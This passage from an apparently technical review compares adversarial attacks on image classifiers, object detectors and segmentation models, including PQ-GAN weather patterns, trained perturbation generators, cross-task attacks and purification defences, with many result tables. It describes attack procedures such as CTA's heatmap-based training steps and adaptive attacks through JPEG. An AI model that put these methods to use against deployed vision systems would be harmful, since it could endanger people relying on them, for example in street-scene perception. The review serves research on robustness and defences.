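|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| FGSM | 54.3% | 56.4% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| C&W | 55.8% | 57.6% | 60.1% | 53.1% |
| Vignetting | 55.5% | 54.7% | 55.6% | 48.0% |
| Raindrops | 49.1% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 46.5% |

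Raindrops lower accuracy by 19 points on average, compared with 14 for FGSM and 16 for vignetting. The difference is modest for a pattern that can change pixels by 60, and the average drop is far smaller than the 65 points that ResNet-18 itself loses.

The test also lacks a useful control with raindrops generated from random latent codes. Even raindrops that weren't optimised to fool a classifier can cause mistakes by hiding part of an object. The drop to about 2% on ResNet-18 is probably too large to be explained this way, but obstruction could account for much of the loss on the other classifiers.

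Generators trained to fool a surrogate transfer much better than PQ-GAN, though Gao and colleagues did not compare them. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested five such generators, with an L∞ limit of 16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four standard convolutional classifiers all labelled correctly. GAP fooled VGG-19 on 87.4% of images, BIA on 97.8% and CDA on 99.2%. Gao and colleagues' raindrops reduced VGG-19's correct answers by only about 28%. The two studies used different surrogates and photographs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. PQ-GAN's generators are not trained to fool a classifier, and its search fits each pattern to one surrogate and one photograph.

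Zhao and colleagues also submitted 100 images per attack to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose model and training data were unknown to them. BIA changed the top label for 88 images, CDA for 86 and PGD for 55. The service uses its own set of labels, so in some of these cases both the old and new labels may fit the picture.

### Trained generators in a 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests trained generators against five defences, using 1,000 images and an L∞ limit of 16. The defences are HGD, adversarial training, randomised smoothing, DiffPure and NRP, a purification network that learns to remove changes that disturb a classifier's features.

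DSVA is a 2025 generator trained to disturb the features of two transformers that learned from unlabelled images. OPS, also from 2025, computes each perturbation directly, without a generator, by averaging over random changes to both the image and the surrogate. Each figure is the share of attacked images that the defended model misclassifies.

| Attack | HGD | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
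|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.9% | 39.7% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| CDA | 94.8% | 42.1% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| LTP | 97.3% | 41.1% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| DSVA | 72.7% | 42.5% | 33.2% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| OPS | 98.1% | 60.9% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

LTP scores 41.1% against the adversarially trained model, but most of this is probably due to mistakes that the model makes without an attack, since even weak attacks score about 40%. Wang and colleagues do not report the defended models' clean error rates, but the lowest score of any generator is 38.4%, so LTP probably adds no more than about three points. Against randomised smoothing, LTP scores about three points more than I-FGSM.

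In tests by Zhao and colleagues, defended models misclassified 2.0% of clean images with HGD, 8.3% with DiffPure and 22.2% with adversarial training. Their adversarially trained model differs from the one in the 2026 benchmark, and their selection of photographs lowers the error rates. The 8.3% for DiffPure is close to I-FGSM's 8.7% in the benchmark. If the benchmark's clean error rate with DiffPure is similar, LTP causes about 17 or 18 points of its 26.0%.

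Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem, because a model rarely makes the attacker's chosen mistake by chance. The strongest targeted generator in the benchmark, M3D, learns from two surrogates and tries to reduce the disagreement between them. It produced the target label for 80.2% of images against HGD, but for only 1.7% against DiffPure, 0.4% against randomised smoothing and 0.2% (two of 1,000 images) against adversarial training.

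HGD offers almost no protection against LTP or CDA, while adversarial training and randomised smoothing block most of their effect. But OPS does much better than any of the generators against those two defences. It scores 60.9% against the adversarially trained model, about 20 points more than the weakest attacks. How well the two defences work therefore depends on the attack, and trained generators are no longer the strongest test of them.

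### Is it the size of the change or its structure?

Gao and colleagues attribute part of their patterns' survival to the size of the change. In the 2022 version, they reduced the data to two dimensions and plotted how attacked images move during the search. JPEG compression moved a C&W image back across the boundary between two classes, but an image with their pattern had moved too far to be brought back. They attribute this distance to the lack of a limit on pixel values.

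C&W is a poor comparison for judging the effect of structure, because it is designed to find the smallest change that works. Its images lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance might reverse the result. Adding raindrops, by contrast, can change a pixel by up to 76, and the search continues for 300 steps.

Attacks without such a limit do not always survive defences, though. The haze and vignetting attacks have none, yet JPEG restores more than half of the accuracy they remove. JPEG preserves gradual changes in brightness well, so these attacks may have worked partly through fine detail. The haze images had by far the worst PIQE score, which would fit this explanation.

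Nobody seems to have compared PQ-GAN's patterns with pixel noise of equal size. Bounded generators can be compared more closely with pixel noise, because Zhao and colleagues gave all attacks the same per-pixel limit. The attacks still differ in size, because PGD leaves many pixels below the limit, while generators tend to use nearly all of it. The table's second column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, calculated from Zhao and colleagues' image-quality scores. Their GAPF attack appears to be LTP under another name.

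| Attack | Typical change, 0–255 scale | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 22.2% |
| PGD | 10.0 | 84.5% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 22.1% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 14.6 | 87.5% | 49.4% | 21.4% | 22.6% |
| GAP | 14.0 | 93.9% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| GAPF | 13.7 | 99.8% | 14.3% | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| BIA | 15.0 | 98.7% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
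| CDA | 15.7 | 99.9% | 3.9% | 62.0% | 26.0% |

Zhao and colleagues explain the DiffPure results by frequency. DiffPure adds and removes fine random noise, so it should remove fine perturbations but leave the smoother patterns that generators make. CDA's 62.0%, compared with 13.1% for PGD, fits this explanation well.

The other generators fit this explanation less well. I-FGSM with momentum, which uses no generator, makes changes about as large as theirs and has a 21.4% success rate against DiffPure. GAP and BIA score slightly lower, and GAPF only 7.5 points higher. Most of the difference between PGD and these three generators could therefore come from the size of the changes. CDA's result probably depends on structure, since its changes are only slightly larger than BIA's but its success rate is three times as high. So the particular pattern matters, and patterns made by a generator don't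 always survive DiffPure.

Structure makes the attack weaker against NRP. PGD scores 78.9%, while GAP, BIA and CDA score below 4%. These three scores are lower than the 9.8% error rate on clean images, so NRP seems to damage some clean photographs while restoring attacked ones almost perfectly.

But the two studies report very different results against NRP. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, CDA succeeds on 70.8% of images, compared with 3.9% in the other study. The studies may have used different versions or settings of NRP, or different generators. CDA and LTP both score higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, the benchmark's usual surrogate, which suggests that their generators were trained against another model. Until someone explains the difference, neither figure is a good guide to how NRP would perform elsewhere.

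Pixel noise isn't always easy to remove, either. Zhao and colleagues tested three simple cleaning methods: reducing the number of grey levels, replacing random pixels with their neighbours and smoothing the result, and randomly resizing and padding the image. PGD still succeeded on 98% to 100% of images. The defended classifier seems to have been ResNet-50, which was also the surrogate, so this was close to a white-box test. Zhao and colleagues note that the methods had worked in earlier tests with much smaller perturbations. Gao and colleagues do not state the perturbation limit they used for FGSM, but a small limit may partly explain why JPEG compression removed the noise so well.

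### Defences trained for the pattern

Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that a defence tends to work against particular kinds of attack, and that none works against all of them. A fair test of the raindrop attack would therefore include a defence designed for raindrops. Of the defences tested here, NRP comes closest. According to Zhao and colleagues, it was trained on perturbations with recognisable structure, which is why it removes generated patterns well in their tests but pixel noise poorly.

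Networks that remove rain or snow from photographs should be easy to find. Gao and colleagues took their snowflake examples from research on snow removal, and their formula for adding rain streaks from research on rain removal. A rain-removal network typically learns to recover the clean picture from pairs of pictures, one clean and one with rain added, so a defender could place it in front of the classifier like any other purifier. Gao and colleagues did not test such a network.

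Rain removal might work better than the general defences, because PQ-GAN's patterns have to look like real rain. The attacker can choose where the streaks fall but cannot easily turn them into something else. But removing a streak means guessing what was behind it, and a poor guess could also mislead the classifier. A test would need to apply rain removal to photographs with optimised rain, random rain and no added rain, then compare the results.

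A defender could also try to recognise the attack instead of removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell which of 24 attacks had produced an image, using 400 examples of each. It was right 60.4% of the time overall and every time for the five trained generators. The victim model's predictions can also reveal an attack, since it labelled nearly all the CDA images "harp". However, the ResNet-18 only had to tell attacks apart, and Zhao and colleagues did not test how often it would mistake a clean photograph for an attack. Attacks that look like natural rain would be harder to flag, because a detector would also flag photographs of real rain.

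### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account while making the perturbation. Defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on another network's output probabilities, cut one attack's success from 95% to under 0.5% in a test cited by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner then designed the C&W attack with distillation in mind, and it succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks.

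In their defence test, Gao and colleagues did not adapt any of the attacks in this way. They made the raindrops against an undefended ResNet-18 and applied the defences afterwards. An attacker who expected JPEG could include compression in each of the 300 search steps. JPEG's rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker would need to replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The same approach would work against a rain-removal network, which already has usable gradients. The 9.7% accuracy under JPEG and FGSM's 61.5% are therefore not worst cases for the defender.

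DiffPure is harder to attack directly. The attacker has to calculate a gradient through many denoising steps, as in the diffusion attacks described earlier. The defence also draws new random noise each time, so a perturbation that works with one draw may fail with the next, and the attacker has to average the gradient over many draws. In its original evaluation, DiffPure withstood adaptive attacks better than adversarial training did. Later researchers calculated the gradient more accurately and repeated the attack over more random draws, and found diffusion purification considerably weaker than first reported.

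Transfer attacks don't need the purifier's gradients, because they use only those of an undefended surrogate. Zhao and colleagues concluded from CDA's 62.0% that DiffPure gives a false sense of security. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS reached 88.9% against DiffPure, also without using the purifier's gradients.

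## How well do the attacks work on detection and segmentation models?

An attacker needs to change only one label to fool a classifier, but must spoil many outputs in the same picture to substantially lower the score of a detector or segmentation model. Gao and colleagues used PQ-GAN's rain streaks to cut the scores of two models for street scenes by 90% and 94%, but they did not test how much of that drop ordinary rain would have caused.

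### Large images, many outputs and context

A Cityscapes photograph has about 2.1 million pixels. If an attack makes a semantic segmentation model mislabel one car of 100 by 60 pixels, the labels of the other 99.7% of pixels are unaffected.

The rest of the picture can also help the model resist the attack. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a motorcycle and its rider. A model that recognises the rider can use that to label the motorcycle, even if the attack has disturbed the motorcycle's own features. When the researchers removed the background around the objects, attacks lowered mIoU further. This fits their explanation, though a picture without its background may also be easier to disrupt for other reasons.

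Against detection and segmentation models, a pattern over the whole image has an advantage over a local patch. A patch of 200 by 200 pixels covers less than 2% of a Cityscapes photograph and can affect distant objects only through the parts of the model that combine information from large areas. A whole-image pattern changes the pixels of every object and its surroundings. Still, Gao and colleagues' results show that a patch can do great damage to a detector whose weights the attacker knows.

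### PQ-GAN on street scenes

Gao and colleagues ran the 300-step search on all 500 Cityscapes validation photographs, attacking Faster R-CNN for object detection and Mask R-CNN for instance segmentation. They then tried the attacked images on two other detectors, YOLOv3 and the transformer-based Deformable DETR, and on two other instance segmentation models, PointRend and SOLO.

The comparison included two local patches for detectors, DPatch and AdvPatch. This AdvPatch is not the cardboard patch of the same name in Hu and colleagues' clothing tests. UAP is a bounded universal perturbation. The tables show mAP, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

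| Attack made on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 46.6 | 32.8 |
| DPatch | 8.8 | 20.2 | 12.3 |
| AdvPatch | 5.5 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| UAP | 12.1 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Rain streaks | 4.2 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Lens dirt | 5.3 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Snowflakes | 4.9 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Raindrops | 5.8 | 11.0 | 7.7 |

| Attack made on Mask R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | SOLO | PointRend |
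|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| UAP | 6.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Rain streaks | 2.1 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Lens dirt | 3.0 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Snowflakes | 2.4 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Raindrops | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

AdvPatch is almost as strong as rain streaks on Faster R-CNN itself, but on Deformable DETR it leaves mAP 6.2 points higher than rain streaks do. UAP is weaker than both patches on Faster R-CNN but stronger than both on the other two detectors. Covering the whole image therefore seems to help an attack transfer to other detectors, whether or not the pattern looks like weather.

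In instance segmentation, PQ-GAN has little or no advantage over UAP on unfamiliar models. UAP does better than lens dirt on both PointRend and SOLO, and better than raindrops on SOLO. UAP also had a harder task, because it uses one pattern for every photograph, while PQ-GAN fits a new pattern to each, and because the UAP method that Gao and colleagues cite needs no training images. A bounded attack fitted to each photograph would have been a closer comparison, but they did not include one for these tasks.

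The scores for snowflakes and raindrops on Faster R-CNN may be swapped. One table in the 2022 version of the paper gives 4.9 for snowflakes and 5.8 for raindrops, while another gives the reverse. The 2024 version by Gao and colleagues gives only 4.9 for snowflakes and 5.8 for raindrops. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with other attacks.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether attacks made for one task work on the other. Rain streaks made on Faster R-CNN lowered Mask R-CNN's mAP from 36.4 to 5.1, compared with 9.6 for AdvPatch and 12.2 for UAP. Snowflakes made on Mask R-CNN lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP the most, from 40.3 to 8.2, while UAP lowered it to 13.5.

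This is an easy form of transfer between tasks. He and colleagues built Mask R-CNN by adding a mask branch to Faster R-CNN, so the two models share most of their design. Because Mask R-CNN outputs masks only for objects it has detected, an attack on detection also removes the masks. Transfer from a detector to a semantic segmentation model, which doesn't use boxes, would be a stricter test.

### Does structure protect the pattern from defences?

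Gao and colleagues applied the same five purification defences as in their classification test. These are the results for Faster R-CNN, which scored 40.3 without an attack:

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | High-frequency suppression | HGD | APE-GAN | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 8.8 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| AdvPatch | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| UAP | 12.1 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
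| Rain streaks | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Lens dirt | 5.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

The defences raise mAP under rain streaks to between 5.0 and 8.8. In Gao and colleagues' own results, JPEG raises mAP under UAP only from 12.1 to 14.7, which contradicts their claim that JPEG, high-frequency suppression and HGD are very effective against bounded attacks such as UAP.

The best defence restores 11% of the lost mAP against UAP and 13% against rain streaks. Against DPatch, Defense-GAN restores 40%. The share restored therefore differs much more between local patches and whole-image patterns than between natural-looking patterns and bounded ones.

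Results for Mask R-CNN are similar. Rain streaks lower its mAP to 2.1, and the defences raise it to 2.9 with JPEG and 6.0 with Defense-GAN. Under UAP, mAP rises from 6.3 to 7.2 with JPEG and 7.3 with Defense-GAN. The 2024 version leaves out the defence tests for both tasks.

An attack on these tasks doesn't need a structured pattern to survive mild JPEG compression. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (Liang and Pun, 2026) tested attacks that adjust each image directly, with an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. One of them lowered the average mIoU of nine Cityscapes models from 66.2 to 6.6, and JPEG raised it only to 7.6. The same kind of attack lowered the average mAP of ten detectors from 40.2 to 2.9, and JPEG raised it to 3.4. The JPEG quality setting was 90, so stronger compression might have removed more of the perturbation.

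As in the classification test, Gao and colleagues do not report scores for clean photographs passed through each defence. Those scores matter more here because a GAN that redraws a street scene could easily lose some of its many small objects.

### How much damage would ordinary rain do?

As in their classification test, Gao and colleagues report no control that uses rain generated from random latent codes. The drop in mAP therefore combines the effect of the search with the effect of streaks hiding objects.

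Such a control could also change how we read the defence results. Suppose random rain alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 40.3 to 10. Optimising the rain would then account for only the further drop to 4.2. Defense-GAN, which raises the score to 8.8, would have undone about 80% of that further drop, even though the detector would still perform badly.

The rain itself seems to contribute to the drop in detection performance. Rain streaks removed 76% of mAP on YOLOv3 and 80% on Deformable DETR, but only 24% to 27% of accuracy on the classifiers that Gao and colleagues did not use in the search. Detectors may be more alike than classifiers, but rain may also hide small, distant cars more easily than the single large object in a typical ImageNet photograph.

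The rain formula may add to the damage, because it includes fog that thickens with distance. The share of an object's light that gets through is

e^(−β·d)

where d is the distance and β sets the thickness of the fog. They set β to 0.04. If d is in metres, only 14% of the light from a car 50 metres away gets through, whatever latent code the attacker chooses.

Two studies from 2026 give a rough idea of how weather affects these models when it isn't optimised as an attack. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 photographs taken on clear days and tested them on 3,134 real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow or at night. DETR, the least robust detector, kept 69% of its clear-weather mAP50 (mAP at the 0.50 threshold alone), averaged over the four conditions. The largest drop in the study was 62.9%, at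 night.

PQ-GAN's rain streaks removed 90% of Faster R-CNN's mAP, far more than the average loss of 31% in Mahin and colleagues' test, so weather alone probably does not explain the whole effect. But the comparison is loose, because their photographs came from a different dataset, which could have caused some of the loss. They also used mAP50, which penalizes misplaced boxes less than the mAP that Gao and colleagues used. PQ-GAN's rain may also be heavier than the rain in the real photographs.

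In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) added unoptimised rain at ten intensities to the Cityscapes validation photographs, the same set that Gao and colleagues attacked. Their method adds reflections on the road, then puddles, fog and finally ten layers of streaks for different distances. Running Gao and colleagues' six models on these images would allow a closer comparison by showing how much performance each model loses to unoptimised rain.

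Tijink and colleagues also cite earlier work in which puddles and cloud cover harmed segmentation more than rain streaks did. If streaks alone do limited damage, more of PQ-GAN's effect must come from its search or from the added fog. Tijink and colleagues consider puddles and reflections essential to realism as well. PQ-GAN adds neither, so a person might notice heavy rain falling on a dry road.

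### What do bounded generators achieve?

The generators that Jeong and colleagues tested had learned to disturb an image classifier, not a detector or a segmentation model. The researchers then ran the altered images on four models for other tasks. The last column gives the average accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers for comparison.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, mIoU | SegFormer, mIoU | Faster R-CNN, mAP50 | DETR, mAP50 | Classifiers, accuracy |
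|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 71.9 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 90.9 |
| CDA | 25.6 | 20.2 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 69.9 |
| LTP | 23.7 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 22.4 | 49.9 |
| BIA | 23.9 | 25.6 | 28.4 | 21.0 | 51.1 |
| GAMA | 23.7 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| FACL | 23.8 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 20.9 | 44.1 |
| PDCL | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.5 | 21.4 | 43.9 |

All six attacks cut the segmentation score by about two-thirds and the detection score by roughly half to two-thirds. These results are stronger evidence that attacks transfer between tasks than the results for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, because the surrogate was a classifier.

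However, improvements against classifiers have not carried over to detection and segmentation models. FACL and PDCL leave the bird, car and aircraft classifiers about seven points less accurate than BIA does, but their detection and segmentation scores are within one point of BIA's. CDA is by far the weakest attack on the classifiers, yet it lowers average mIoU the most because it is so effective against SegFormer, a transformer. The attacks may all disrupt texture in a similar way, with the later refinements adding little to the disruption.

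Adding SCGA, Jeong and colleagues' method for keeping the generator's early features steady, lowers average mIoU and average mAP50 by 0.2 to 1.4 points each. When added to CDA, SCGA lowers the classifiers' accuracy by 15.1 points but average mIoU by only 0.2. With BIA as the base, steadying the early blocks worked best on classifiers, but steadying the late blocks gave the lowest mIoU, 22.8 compared with 23.4. The choice of blocks made almost no difference for detection.

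Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024), in *Cross-Task Attack*, designed a generator specifically to work across tasks. The method, CTA, uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that most influence a model's output. To train the generator, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Compute heatmaps of a clean image for a classifier, a detector and a segmentation model.
2. Average the three heatmaps and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.
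3. Subtract each value from 1, so that regions all three models neglect receive high values. If the combined heatmap is 0.9 on a cow and 0.1 on the grass, the new map has 0.1 on the cow and 0.9 on the grass.
4. Pass the image through the generator and cut off changes above the limit.
5. Compute the classifier's heatmap for the altered image, and adjust the generator to reduce the squared difference between this heatmap and the map from step 3.

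The attacker needs no labels, and the detector and segmentation model only help to choose where the classifier's attention should go. Zeng and colleagues trained the generator on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, and tested it on the dataset's validation photographs. They also included random noise as a control. These are the scores with an L∞ limit of 16:

| Attack | YOLOv3, mAP | Faster R-CNN, mAP | DeepLabv3, mIoU | FCN, mIoU |
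|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 51.2 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 53.7 | 44.7 | 71.2 | 64.2 |
| DR | 38.0 | 30.9 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| Combined iterative attack | 27.1 | 18.9 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| CTA | 19.5 | 16.5 | 32.1 | 22.7 |

DR is an earlier cross-task attack that makes the values in a network's feature maps more uniform. The combined iterative attack uses several techniques for improving transfer between classifiers. Noise lowers each model's score by only 5 to 7 points, so nearly all of CTA's effect comes from its particular pattern.

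CTA's lead depends on the limit. At a limit of 10, CTA is 6.6 points ahead of the combined attack on YOLOv3, but only 0.3 ahead on Faster R-CNN and 0.5 on DeepLabv3. It may also have benefited from training on the same dataset that Zeng and colleagues used for these tests. They did not compare CTA with other trained generators such as BIA, or replace the heatmap loss with a simpler one, so the results don't show that CTA works because it redirects attention.

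Adversarial training gave little protection at the larger limit. Under CTA, an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored 19.4, compared with 16.5 for the ordinary model, and an adversarially trained FCN scored 24.1, compared with 22.7. The training also lowered FCN's score on clean photographs by 10.6 points. Song and colleagues also found that DeepLabV3+ stayed below 40 mIoU under their attack after adversarial training.

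### Why do attacks on segmentation models transfer poorly?

In Liang and Pun's tests, CosPGD, an attack designed for segmentation, lowered the surrogate's mIoU to 0.06. The eight other Cityscapes models still averaged 37.6, compared with 65.9 without an attack. Recent studies offer three explanations for this kind of gap between the surrogate and other models.

Liang and Pun trace part of the problem to a mistake researchers made when adapting attacks from classification. Many attacks that transfer well between classifiers randomly rotate, resize or rearrange the image before each gradient calculation. Swapping the two halves of a picture leaves the label "cat" correct but makes a map of labels wrong.

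Suppose a row of four pixels has the labels car, car, road, road. If the attacker swaps the two halves of the image, the correct prediction becomes road, road, car, car. All four predictions now differ from the old labels, so the loss is high even though the model has made no mistake, and the gradient is misleading. Liang and Pun therefore rearrange the labels in the same way as the image. For detection, they recalculate the corners of each box and split any box that a cut runs through.

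The table shows the average mIoU of the eight Cityscapes models other than the surrogate, DeepLabV3, recalculated from their published scores.

| Attack | Original labels | Rearranged labels |
|---|---|---|
| DEM | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| SIA | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| I-C | 30.8 | 15.0 |
| BSR | 40.1 | 10.9 |

DEM moves the image content least and gains least from the correction, while BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks, improves by 29 points. This is good evidence for the explanation. I-C is usually the strongest of the four against classifiers but is the weakest here after the correction, another sign that results on classifiers are a poor guide to results on these tasks.

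Bounded attacks can be very strong after this correction. With YOLOv5 as the surrogate, SIA lowered the average mAP of nine other detectors from 40.3 to 3.2, a loss of 92%. PQ-GAN's rain streaks lowered the scores of the two detectors they transferred to by 76% and 80%. The datasets and models differ, but strong transfer doesn't appear to require visible patterns.

CosPGD doesn't rearrange the image, so misaligned labels cannot explain its poor transfer. Song and colleagues attribute it to context and overfitting to the surrogate model. Different segmentation models rely on different regions of the same picture, so a perturbation fitted to one model's regions may miss those of another. Their attack, SegTrans, keeps 16 randomly placed squares of the image, blacks out the rest, and calculates the gradient from what remains. It uses five of these masked images at each step, so the perturbation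 cannot depend on one arrangement of objects.

With FCN as the surrogate, SegTrans lowered the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ model on PASCAL VOC by 62.6 points, compared with 37.9 for PGD and only about 2.5 for random noise. Song and colleagues report that SegTrans beat EBAD, an attack that uses several surrogates, by an average of 8.55 points. All the attacks had an L∞ limit of 8, but judging from the image-quality scores, SegTrans typically changed each pixel value by about 7.5, while PGD and EBAD changed it by about 3.3. Part of SegTrans's lead may therefore come from using more of the allowed change.

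In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and Shin (2025) note that segmentation models produce similar features for separate objects of the same class, such as several parked cars. An ordinary attack tends to leave these features similar, so it repeats the same disturbance on each car, and all the copies may fail on another model for the same reason. FSPGD first makes the features of similar objects differ, then gradually shifts to moving every feature away from its value in the clean image.

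This explanation and Huang and colleagues' finding that repeating a small patch improves transfer between classifiers can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A classifier combines evidence from the whole picture into one label, and repetition may strengthen that evidence, whereas an attack on a segmentation model has to cause a separate error for each car.

Trained generators could avoid some of these problems. LTP and BIA use no labels, so misaligned labels cannot affect them. Learning from many pictures may also make a pattern depend less on one arrangement of objects. But Liang and Pun write that generative strategies "remain largely unexplored" for segmentation and detection. Jeong and colleagues tested generators that had learned from a classifier, and CTA's gradients also pass through a classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators directly against a Cityscapes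 segmentation model in 2017, before the feature losses of LTP and BIA. A natural next test would be to train a generator with a feature loss and a modern segmentation model as the surrogate.
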